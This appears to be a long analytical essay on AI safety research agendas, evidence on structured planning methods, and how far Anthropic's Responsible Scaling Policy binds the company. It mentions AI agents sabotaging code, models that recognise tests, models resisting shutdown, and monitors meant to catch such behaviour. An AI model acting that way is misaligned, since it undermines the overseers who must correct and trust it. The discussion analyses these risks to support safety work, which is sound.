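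| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Scenario | MIRI's governance team | Prefers work towards a halt | The team expects to tackle only a small part of the list. It asks what each scenario would require | Poses this as a research question for one scenario: how could a national project tell that its strategy was too dangerous? |
| *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker and colleagues) | Importance and cost-effectiveness | Interviews, a 14-person workshop and seven further experts | Two top-ten rankings | Experts' estimates of effort, which include coordination as well as money | No rule for single topics, but the authors call the whole list a first draft |

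The hypothetical team that wants to catch a coding agent's sabotage could place its work in all four agendas. The work would come under scalable oversight in the 2016 paper and under system monitoring in the Singapore Consensus. MIRI's team asks for a safety plan that would let a national project notice when its approach had become too dangerous, and a sabotage detector could be part of that plan. Gekker and colleagues include threat modelling for AI that attacks the computers it runs on, rank it fifth for cost-effectiveness and suggest controlled experiments. Only this agenda would help the team's managers compare the work with other work they could do.

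### How the Singapore Consensus changed in a year

A second conference took place in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a revised Consensus that July. More than 100 people took part again, this time from 13 countries. The contributors include staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appear in the 2025 list. These are the main changes to the research topics:

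| Topic | 2025 | 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph at the end of the control section | A fourth main area with three subsections | Growing incidents show that prevention alone is not enough |
| Models with downloadable weights | Part of a passage on tampering | Their own subsection | They trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months, and users can strip out their safeguards |
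| Models that can tell they are being tested | A brief mention | A major problem for evaluations | Some test results are no longer trustworthy |
| Interactions among AI agents | Mostly a testing problem | Also a design problem, with a subsection of its own | People increasingly use several agents together |
| Mechanistic interpretability | A unique way to assess what happens inside a model | Kept, but its practical value is "unclear" | New tools may not beat simple ones |
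| Scalable oversight | A promising way to control very capable systems | Kept, with a warning | It could also help developers build systems that people can't monitor |
| Measurement science, model editing, model organisms, corrigibility | Each has a heading | No headings | None |

Societal resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from the harm that AI causes, for instance by patching critical software quickly after an AI system finds a flaw in it. Much of this new area was already part of control in 2025, including incident response, the monitoring of users and the tracking of models and computer chips. The larger additions are research on how companies use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them, and on institutions for a world with many AI agents, such as systems for tracking an agent's reputation.

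The reason for promoting resilience makes some sense under defence in depth, because resilience prevents much more harm when the earlier layers work badly. Suppose that each of the three earlier layers independently misses 10% of the harm that reaches it. Then 0.1% of the harm gets through, and a fourth layer, resilience, that stops half of the remainder prevents only 0.05% of the original harm. If each of the three layers misses 50%, then 12.5% gets through, and the same fourth layer prevents 6.25%.

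But better prevention is also worth more in that case. Improving one of the three weak layers so that it misses 25% instead of 50% would prevent as much harm as adding the fourth layer. The growth in incidents shows that something needs to improve, but only a comparison of costs could show what, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues don't make one. They also say that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and that market incentives weren't enough to make companies use them. This is an argument for rules and incentives at least as much as for research on resilience. Their case is stronger for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

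Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explain their additions but not their deletions, which include the heading on model organisms. These are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether safety methods can find it. In 2025, Song and colleagues called this work important and cited a survey that found too little of it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues dropped the heading a year later without saying whether researchers had filled the gap.

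A corrigible system lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down. The 2026 edition no longer has a heading for corrigibility, though it cites recent experiments on models that resist being shut down. A companion report on AI agents includes "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing them. That should help companies stop today's agents, but corrigibility research also covers how to design a very capable system that has no incentive to interfere when people try to stop it.

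Editing may partly explain the cuts. The 2026 introduction to the development section still lists model editing, which no longer has a subsection, and one passage refers to a section 1.6 that doesn't exist. Measurement science seems to have been merged into the section on evaluations, which now covers some of the same problems. Readers can't tell whether the contributors thought a missing topic was solved, hopeless or less urgent, or whether they just needed the space. A researcher deciding whether to continue with one of those topics would find the reason more useful than the cut itself.

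The two downgrades are more informative. The doubt about mechanistic interpretability matches Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders, and it gives researchers a clear standard, which is to beat simple methods. The warning about scalable oversight affects the debate methods central to AISI's safety case sketch. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which researchers use safety to justify work that has no net safety benefit. A way to supervise systems too complex for people to check might encourage companies to build them. AISI's team could reply that companies will build them anyway. The Consensus doesn't settle this disagreement, but funders who read it will learn that it exists.

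The 2026 edition also does more to set priorities. It names three groups of research problems as critical: misuse, models with downloadable weights, and models that undermine oversight. It also lists the research that experts judge most urgent in each of seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to child safety. However, these lists and a final list of recurring themes refer to 16 of the main report's 21 subsections, so they rank the research only loosely. The five omitted subsections include those on interpretability, mathematical verification and honesty, which is AISI's first goal. The conclusion acknowledges that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the objectives.

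### Does a list that excludes nothing set priorities?

The Singapore Conference on AI's web page about the 2025 Consensus gives "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal. Prioritising them is much harder than identifying them. Broad agendas are open to the complaint that they include everything and so set no priorities. A funder with money for three projects can't use an agenda that recommends thirty to choose between them, and every applicant can quote it in support. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a favourable commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, says the Consensus is "not merely a list of ideas". But it describes all three research areas as deserving urgent attention, which doesn't help anyone choose, because those areas cover everything in the document.

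Consensus procedures encourage agendas that include every participant's topics. Participants have a strong reason to defend their own topics and little reason to attack anyone else's, so including them all is the easiest compromise. A committee that combines existing agendas may also overestimate agreement on a topic, for example by treating six agendas as independent opinions when five of them took the topic from the first.

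The best defence of a broad list is that it isn't meant to rank topics. Gekker and colleagues observe that people and organisations may struggle to see where their efforts would matter most, or how to begin. A newcomer who has never heard of reward hacking needs an overview of the field before a ranking. The best topic also depends on the person. A cryptographer can probably contribute more to protecting model weights than to a national deterrence strategy, however the panel scored them. An official ranking, like a single plan for the field, could also lead everyone to make the same mistake.

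Broad lists can also help rivals cooperate. Both editions of the Consensus mark "areas of mutual interest", where companies or countries could share results without giving up much of an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus already do with aviation safety information. The 2026 examples include filters that remove child abuse images and bioweapon instructions from training data. American and Chinese companies can share such filters without agreeing on whether they matter more than interpretability, and arguing about rank might make them less willing to sign anything.

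These are good reasons to publish a broad list, but such a list doesn't help people choose between its topics, and they may need that help more now. In 2016 there were few accounts of what a machine learning researcher could do about AI safety, so five well-described problems were valuable in any order. Ten years later, plenty of people had research to propose, and the difficulty was choosing between the proposals. AISI's Alignment Project funded fewer than one in ten of its applicants.

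A large group will probably find it harder than a small one to agree on an order of priority. A single team at MIRI could name a favourite scenario, while the contributors in Singapore couldn't all agree on priorities. But Gekker and colleagues produced a ranking by averaging their experts' scores, which didn't require the experts to agree. The Singapore organisers could do the same. They already bring together over 100 experts, and on the same assumption about how much scores vary, the standard error of an average would fall from about 0.5 with 14 people to 0.2 with 100. They could also publish the spread of scores to show which topics divide the experts. Companies and governments could still endorse the list without endorsing the scores.

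A list can also help by showing where research isn't the main problem. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge the science of child safety comparatively mature and say that progress is held back by a lack of standards, adoption and safeguards that people can't strip out. They make a similar point about labels that identify AI-generated content. They don't say that research funders should spend less on these topics and leave the rest to regulators, though a funder could reasonably do so.

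### Evidence that agendas move money or research

An agenda could change what people work on even if it is vague about priorities. The usual example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical worries into a technical research agenda, from which work on alignment, control and interpretability emerged. Their account is plausible, but we can't tell from it what researchers in these areas would have done without the paper.

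Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers published at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Ethics research here means work on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do. They classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

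The split is less clean than these figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Still, people who worry about present harms seldom wrote papers with people who worry about future harms from the same systems, which is some evidence that the agendas of the time had not coordinated the whole field. The agendas may still have had some effect. The data begin four years after *Concrete Problems* appeared, so they can't show what changed when it did, and they end too early to test the effect of the Singapore Consensus. The Consensus covers topics from both camps, including deepfakes, labour, privacy and loss of control. If it brings the camps together, the share of collaborations that stay within one camp should fall below Roytburg and Miller's baseline over the next few years.

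Anyone who repeats the study must be careful with the keywords, because an agenda can change what researchers call their work without changing the work. If someone who has always studied flawed scoring systems starts to describe them as reward hacking, a keyword search will count a new safety paper.

The Alignment Project is the best evidence that an agenda can attract outsiders, but AISI published the list and offered the money together, and the list alone would probably have drawn far fewer applications. The Singapore Consensus comes with no fund, so it is closer to a test of a list alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report technical progress on most of their topics, but they don't attribute any of it to the 2025 edition. They say investment in AI capabilities is still outpacing safety efforts.

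Even a rise in spending on the listed topics would be little evidence that the list caused it, because spending can also shape the list. The Singapore committee took its topics partly from the agendas of AISI and the leading companies, which were already paying for much of this work. Topics that were growing before the conference would probably have kept growing without it.

A better test would compare topics that an agenda included with similar ones that it narrowly left out. Gekker and colleagues' ranking would suit this test because the experts probably gave similar scores to the areas just above and just below the cut-off. If so, the main difference is that only the areas above it received their own section and a list of suggested projects. Suppose that over three years the number of grants rises from 10 to 22 for the areas just above the cut-off and from 10 to 15 for those just below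 it. The agenda might then be responsible for about seven of the 12 extra grants. The test would require sorting grants by topic, starting from before July 2026, and asking funders whether they had read the paper.

The topics that lost their headings in the Singapore Consensus allow a weaker version of the same test. If work on model organisms and corrigibility slows while work on neighbouring topics continues, the Consensus may have had an influence, unless its editors cut those topics because interest was already fading. Both tests would compare only a handful of topics on each side, so one large grant from a funder who had read neither document could decide the result.

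## Whether a planning structure changes judgement

Tests like these would take years, but psychologists have already tested some simpler structures in other fields. They gave a structure to some people but not others, then compared the two groups' judgements. The results are relevant to an old argument about whether formal planning affects decisions at all.

### Plans that justify what leaders already want

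The political scientist Edward Banfield argued in *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959) that organisations mostly seize opportunities as they come, and that when they do write plans, they haven't carefully compared the alternatives and their likely consequences.

Another political scientist, Aaron Wildavsky, asked what happens because of plans and planners that would not otherwise have happened. His question helps distinguish a plan that disciplines judgement from one that only presents it. In *If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing*, Wildavsky (1973) examined national economic plans and concluded that they had failed everywhere. Japan's plan for 1955 to 1960 called for growth of 5% a year, and the economy grew about twice as fast. The next three official plans also set targets far below actual growth. The last aimed for 8.2% a year, and the country reached nearly 13%. Wildavsky doubted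 that the plans were guiding the economy when growth kept exceeding their targets by so much.

He thought governments kept planning partly because other people wanted to see a plan. The United States asked poor countries for a plan before giving them aid, so they hired economists to write one. It didn't matter whether the plan worked, as long as it looked like a plan. Leaders could also use a plan to impress foreign visitors, or to give the advocates of rational policy something to do away from the real decisions.

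People rarely counted failure against planning, because they defined planning as the attempt to reach goals, and no outcome can show that an attempt didn't take place. Wildavsky therefore called planning a "self-protecting hypothesis". If a country missed its targets, planners could say that it hadn't tried hard enough, or that the process had taught officials to think ahead. Google DeepMind's safety researchers said that their written plans helped them organise their work, which is a defence of the second kind.

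Wildavsky concludes more than his evidence supports. A missed target shows that planners predicted badly, but officials may still have invested differently because of the plan. In his own example, a country that aims for 10% growth and gets 6% misses its target by more than a country that aims for 4% and gets 3%, yet it grows twice as fast. To find out what the plans added, he would have needed to compare countries that had them with similar countries that didn't.

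The management professor Henry Mintzberg made a similar case about companies in *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* (1994). He describes a supermarket chain he had studied with a colleague, where planning was the "articulation, justification, and elaboration" of a vision that the company's leader already had. The planners worked out how many stores to open in shopping centres and when, but they didn't decide to expand there. Mintzberg also imagines a chief executive asking the planner, after a meeting, for a tidy version of the decisions to show everyone else.

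He thinks this is all that formal planning can do, because breaking a goal into steps is different from having a new idea. Edwin Land thought of the Polaroid camera within an hour of his three-year-old daughter asking why she couldn't see her photograph immediately. Other strategies emerge without anyone intending them, as when a salesperson tries a product on a new kind of customer and colleagues copy the idea. DeepMind's use of simple probes to protect Gemini began in much the same way.

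Mintzberg still thinks plans are useful for coordinating people and showing outsiders what an organisation intends. He recommends detailed ones only when the environment is fairly stable and many operations have to fit together, as in an airline's schedule. By that standard, a detailed plan suits a security upgrade much better than a search for new alignment methods. But his evidence consists largely of case studies and his own long experience, and he cites Land without accounting for inventors whose visions failed.

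Fitting a planning structure to a decision already made does no harm if everyone knows that this is what happened. But readers may take the structure as evidence that the alternatives were compared. Suppose the head of the hypothetical sabotage team has wanted to build a probe from the start. She can list ends, ways and means that lead to a probe, and the executives may assume that she compared it with the monitor.

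### Scoring the parts before the whole

People who favour structure often agree that people reach their conclusions too early, and see this as the reason to have one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two business professors, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, make this case in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They say that people form an impression quickly and on little evidence, change it slowly, and interpret ambiguous facts to fit it. Their remedy, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, has three parts:

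1. Before judging the options, the decision makers choose a handful of factors that matter. For a company thinking of buying a competitor, these might include the expected gain in revenue and the quality of the other company's managers.
2. People score each factor separately, using only the evidence about that factor and without influencing one another.
3. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the scores are in, unless someone finds a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud.

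The final decision is still a matter of judgement, and the three authors advise against calculating it from fixed weights. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that the purpose is "basically to delay intuition".

The head of the sabotage team would find it harder to get her way under this protocol. Before anyone compared the two methods, the team would agree to score each on whether it catches unfamiliar kinds of sabotage, whether it still works after the agent is updated and whether staff would act on its alerts. She could still choose the probe even if it scored badly on all three, but her colleagues would have seen the scores. She could no longer decide afterwards that the important criterion was whichever one the probe did well on.

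The evidence comes mainly from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman was serving in the Israeli Army, whose interviewers gave each recruit an overall rating that predicted later success poorly. He had them score six traits separately instead, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say that dozens of later studies have found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones.

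That is strong support for structured hiring, but there is much less evidence that structure improves company strategy. The three authors describe one venture capital firm that adopted their approach. Its members believe the approach led them to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but the authors say that measurable effects "will take years to assess". Wildavsky would expect people who had redesigned their own process to approve of it whether or not their decisions improved.

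Hiring is also an unusually good setting for a structure. An army interviews thousands of recruits and soon sees how they turned out, so it can learn which traits are worth scoring. A safety team might choose two or three projects a year, all different, and never learn whether a rejected one would have worked. The team can copy the army's procedure but has no comparable way to check its own list of factors.

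### What happened when analysts filled in a matrix

Intelligence agencies adopted structured methods on a much larger scale. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a US law of 2004 required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques". The agencies had hardly tested these techniques and adopted them mostly because they looked sensible. (Webb's account of how Lykke's model spread through the US Army is similar.)

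One of the best-known structured methods is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide to the method, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail of how analysts reached their judgement. A sceptic would reply that analysts who had already made up their minds would also want an audit trail.

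An analyst who uses ACH draws a matrix with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. In each cell, she rates how consistent the evidence is with the explanation, from −2 to 2. She removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the explanations, adds up only the negative ratings, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. She then checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

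The scoring rule can give odd results because it counts only the evidence against an explanation. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. That explanation scores −2. A second explanation, which no evidence supports and one piece mildly contradicts, scores −1, so it ranks higher.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training and then used the method. The other half worked however they liked and had the training afterwards. The analysts were young and had an average of 14 months' experience.

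Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and how common each fact was in every tribe. If one treats the clues as independent, the best answer under probability theory is a 46% chance that he belonged to the third tribe, 31% for the fourth, 15% for the second and 8% for the first.

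| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Named the most likely tribe correctly | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

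(Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst in the control group left enough working to judge.)

The analysts with ACH were more thorough in some ways but no better at finding the answer, and neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. ACH has no step for population shares, and hardly anyone who used it took them into account. Most of the ACH group also ignored the method's scoring rule. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the rule requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider better because it loses less information.

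Nine of the 25 people reached a conclusion that didn't match the matrix they had just filled in, so they based it on something other than the matrix's final state. A manager who received only the matrix could have misunderstood why those nine reached their conclusions.

The same analysts also gave each tribe a probability. On average they were wrong by 26 percentage points per tribe with ACH and 21 without it, compared with 33 for random numbers. The gap between the groups could easily be chance, since the data were compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit on this task unlikely without proving that ACH does harm. (These results appeared separately from those in the table, but they come from the same 50 people and count as one test.)

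ACH did make analysts much better at judging which clues were useful. The average correlation between their ratings and a statistical measure of usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 in the control group. In the control group, analysts who judged the clues better were also more accurate about the tribes, but in the ACH group they were hardly more accurate. ACH seems to have helped analysts assess the evidence but not combine it.

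Defenders of ACH can object that the puzzle was artificial, but Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a neat problem should do better on real intelligence, which is messier. That is a fair reply about weighing evidence. But the puzzle supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. Research planners may need that help most, because one of the main dangers of planning backward is leaving out a branch that nobody thought of.

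Other tests have given little support to ACH, though some were very small. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among those without experience of analysis but not among those with it. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants weighed evidence in a criminal case, and some were asked to use ACH. Both groups leaned towards evidence that cleared the suspect, so the bias ACH was expected to correct did not appear, and the group asked to use ACH did not apply it properly. Army intelligence officers in another study resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. It's hard to know how well ACH would work if people followed it, but the effect of a planning method on an organisation depends on how its staff actually use it.

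### Committing before the results

In a registered report, scientists commit to a plan by sending a journal their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and a journal that accepts it promises to publish the study whatever the result. The scientists can still try other analyses, but they have to label them as unplanned.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

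Two kinds of selection could explain the difference. One is that journals reject negative results, or scientists never submit them. The other is that scientists try several analyses and report only the one that worked. If a hypothesis is false and a researcher runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%.

Scientists chose which format to use, so the two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Scientists might choose a registered report when they doubt an idea, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies. But even among those that tested something new, only about half found support for their hypothesis. A rough calculation suggests that unpublished negative results don't fully explain the gap either. If 44% of all studies had positive results and journals published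 every one of those, the published share would reach 96% only if journals published about one negative result in 30. Selective analysis and differences in the hypotheses probably account for some of the gap.

Still, a gap as large as 52 percentage points is good evidence that the freedom to make choices after seeing the results affects what scientists report. The comparison doesn't show that registered reports lead to better research questions, because a team can commit in advance to an experiment that doesn't matter.

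This way of working suits some AI safety research well. Before testing its monitor on unfamiliar sabotage, the sabotage team could write down what catch rate would count as failure. A similar rule would be much harder to write for questions such as whether interpretability is making progress, because people can reinterpret almost any result as a step forward. A company also has no equivalent of the journal. A team that keeps its commitment in its own files can quietly change it, so someone who doesn't depend on the project's success should hold a copy.

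### Combining several judges

The experiment with the 50 analysts also tested a way to correct their answers without changing how they reasoned. The probabilities that an analyst gave the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without. The researchers adjusted each set to the nearest one that added up correctly. For example, if an analyst gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they took 5 points off each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

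Much of this improvement comes from averaging itself, which pulls extreme guesses towards the middle, rather than from the analysts' insight. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by a comparable amount. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the four tribes closer to the correct one, which it didn't do for random numbers, so the analysts knew a little more as a group than most of them did alone. Groups of two or three were enough to achieve most of the reduction in error.

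A research group can easily average its members' scores, since nobody needs to know the right answer, but the judges' errors need to be independent. Suppose five people score a project and each is typically wrong by two points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 0.9 points. If they have all just heard the director praise the project, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 1.5 points. Hearing the director first removes more than half the benefit of having five judges, which is a good reason for people to write down their scores before a meeting.

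Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all five wrongly believe that planted sabotage looks like the real thing, their average will reflect that mistake. A group can reduce this danger by including people from other fields, but it won't know how well that has worked until somebody sees real sabotage.

### How much depends on feedback

In a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, people predicted political events. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), training that lasted less than an hour made their forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than those of a control group. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for something that then happened would be off by 0.3 and score 0.09. An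 improvement of 10% would take an average score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is a modest gain from very little training.

Practice improved accuracy too. The forecasters' questions were settled soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes, which is difficult when questions take much longer to settle. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes experts in 1988 who tried to predict events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence, and often struggled to do better than simple statistical models or even chance. A five-year AI safety plan requires predicting at least as much, and the technology may change more in that time than South African politics did.

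Of these structures, independent scores transfer best to research planning, because they reduce random error even when nobody learns the right answer. Commitments transfer to experiments with a clear result, but less well to whole programmes. Choosing factors in advance restrains selective reasoning but is riskier, because a group that chooses the wrong factors may score every project carefully and still miss the best one. Mintzberg argues that new strategies need new categories, so a sensible compromise would be to revise the factors between rounds of decisions but never during one.

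The evidence is weakest for headings and matrices. Ends, ways and means may work like the ACH matrix, helping people notice a missing item without improving how they weigh what they have found. That is still useful, especially for a new team that has forgotten to ask who will read the alerts. But these experiments give a team no reason to trust its conclusion more because it fits under three headings.

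A group can test with little effort whether a planning exercise changes its members' judgement. Before and after the exercise, each member privately writes down which project they would fund and how confident they are. If ten of the sabotage team's 12 members wanted the monitor at the start and the same ten want it at the end, with the same confidence, the exercise probably changed only the document. If four have switched, the cause could be the structure or a persuasive colleague. To separate the two, the team could split at random into two groups of six, have one use the structure and the other simply talk, and compare how many switch in each. Groups this small would give only a rough answer, but several teams could pool their results.

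## Whether written safety thresholds bind AI companies

Although a small team can run that test on itself, nobody can run it on a chief executive deciding whether to stop a training run. The next best evidence is what companies decided after publishing rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work in 2026, and their written policies show what each had promised beforehand.

### How a conditional commitment works

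In most frontier safety frameworks, a company commits not to continue past a capability threshold until it has certain protections in place. For example, a company that sells a coding agent might promise that once an agent can finish a month-long software project alone, it won't train a more capable one until its monitor catches nine in ten planted acts of sabotage.

People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. The company also decides before it has a finished product to sell and a rival about to release one. The promise gives its safety staff a deadline, because the company has to delay its next model if the monitor isn't ready. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among its policy's successes.

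A company can get out of such a promise by deciding that the agent hasn't quite crossed the threshold, accepting weak evidence that the monitor works, or rewriting the promise, which is usually the only one of these that outsiders can see.

How long a company keeps the promise depends partly on what keeping it costs. Suppose each week of delay costs £50 million, and breaking the promise would cost £400 million in lost customers, staff and trust. Keeping the promise is then cheaper for delays of up to eight weeks. If the required protection takes six weeks to build, the company will probably wait. If nobody knows how to build it, the company will eventually be tempted to break the promise, or to change its terms before having to decide.

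### From a pledge to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

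The promise had an exception from the start. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

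Anthropic also changed its rules over time. According to Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the October 2024 version extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Some tests had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, so the new version dropped the specific margin. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Two months later it stopped requiring ASL-3 security, its current level, to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

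Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. For the change on insiders, it argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. Still, Anthropic was relaxing its rules as it discovered which ones were hard to follow.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the general pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

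| If AI can... | Anthropic will, on its own... | Every leading developer should... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters and access controls | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
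| Help expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security that can resist state-level theft |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the risk and its monitoring in regular Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that its AI systems won't do this |
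| Automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams | Finish ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers users, thieves, its own staff (including the chief executive) and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows but does not guarantee that it will. It writes of the recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

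An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if necessary. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold in the table's last row. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must do at least as well as they do.

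This leaves out the case where at least one close competitor is careless, which is the reason Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy. It also leaves out any case where Anthropic can't tell whether one is, since both promises depend on clear or strong evidence.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that it faces a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

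A company that uses this argument to stay at the frontier has to show that its presence lowers the risk from its rivals by more than its own models add. Suppose that a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and that a careless rival's add 5 points while the careful company stays at the frontier. If the careful company paused, its own point would disappear, but the rival might become more dangerous without its research and example. The pause would raise the total risk from 6 points to 7 if the rival's risk rose to 7, but would lower the total if the rival's risk rose only to 5.5. The careful company's presence might also raise its rivals' risk by making them hurry. Nobody has measured these effects, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in concluding that its presence makes the world safer.

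Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. One was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

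Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one. To reach it, a model would have to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This was also ambiguous, and some readers thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

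Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, in July. Under this version, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI doubled the speed of a company's research while obstacles such as a shortage of chips halved it. Overall progress would look the same as before, and Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

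It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that doesn't automatically justify a higher one. A company that can't tell can act as though the model has crossed it, and Anthropic did something like this when it wrote the sabotage report. If a model crossed the lower threshold, the old rule would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to writing one, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

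They also give a more persuasive reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive protections or pause. That gave it an incentive not to make the declaration, and so to publicly understate the risk. A Risk Report can't stop a release, so Anthropic can more easily write it honestly, but the report is also easier to ignore.

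### What the remaining promises exclude

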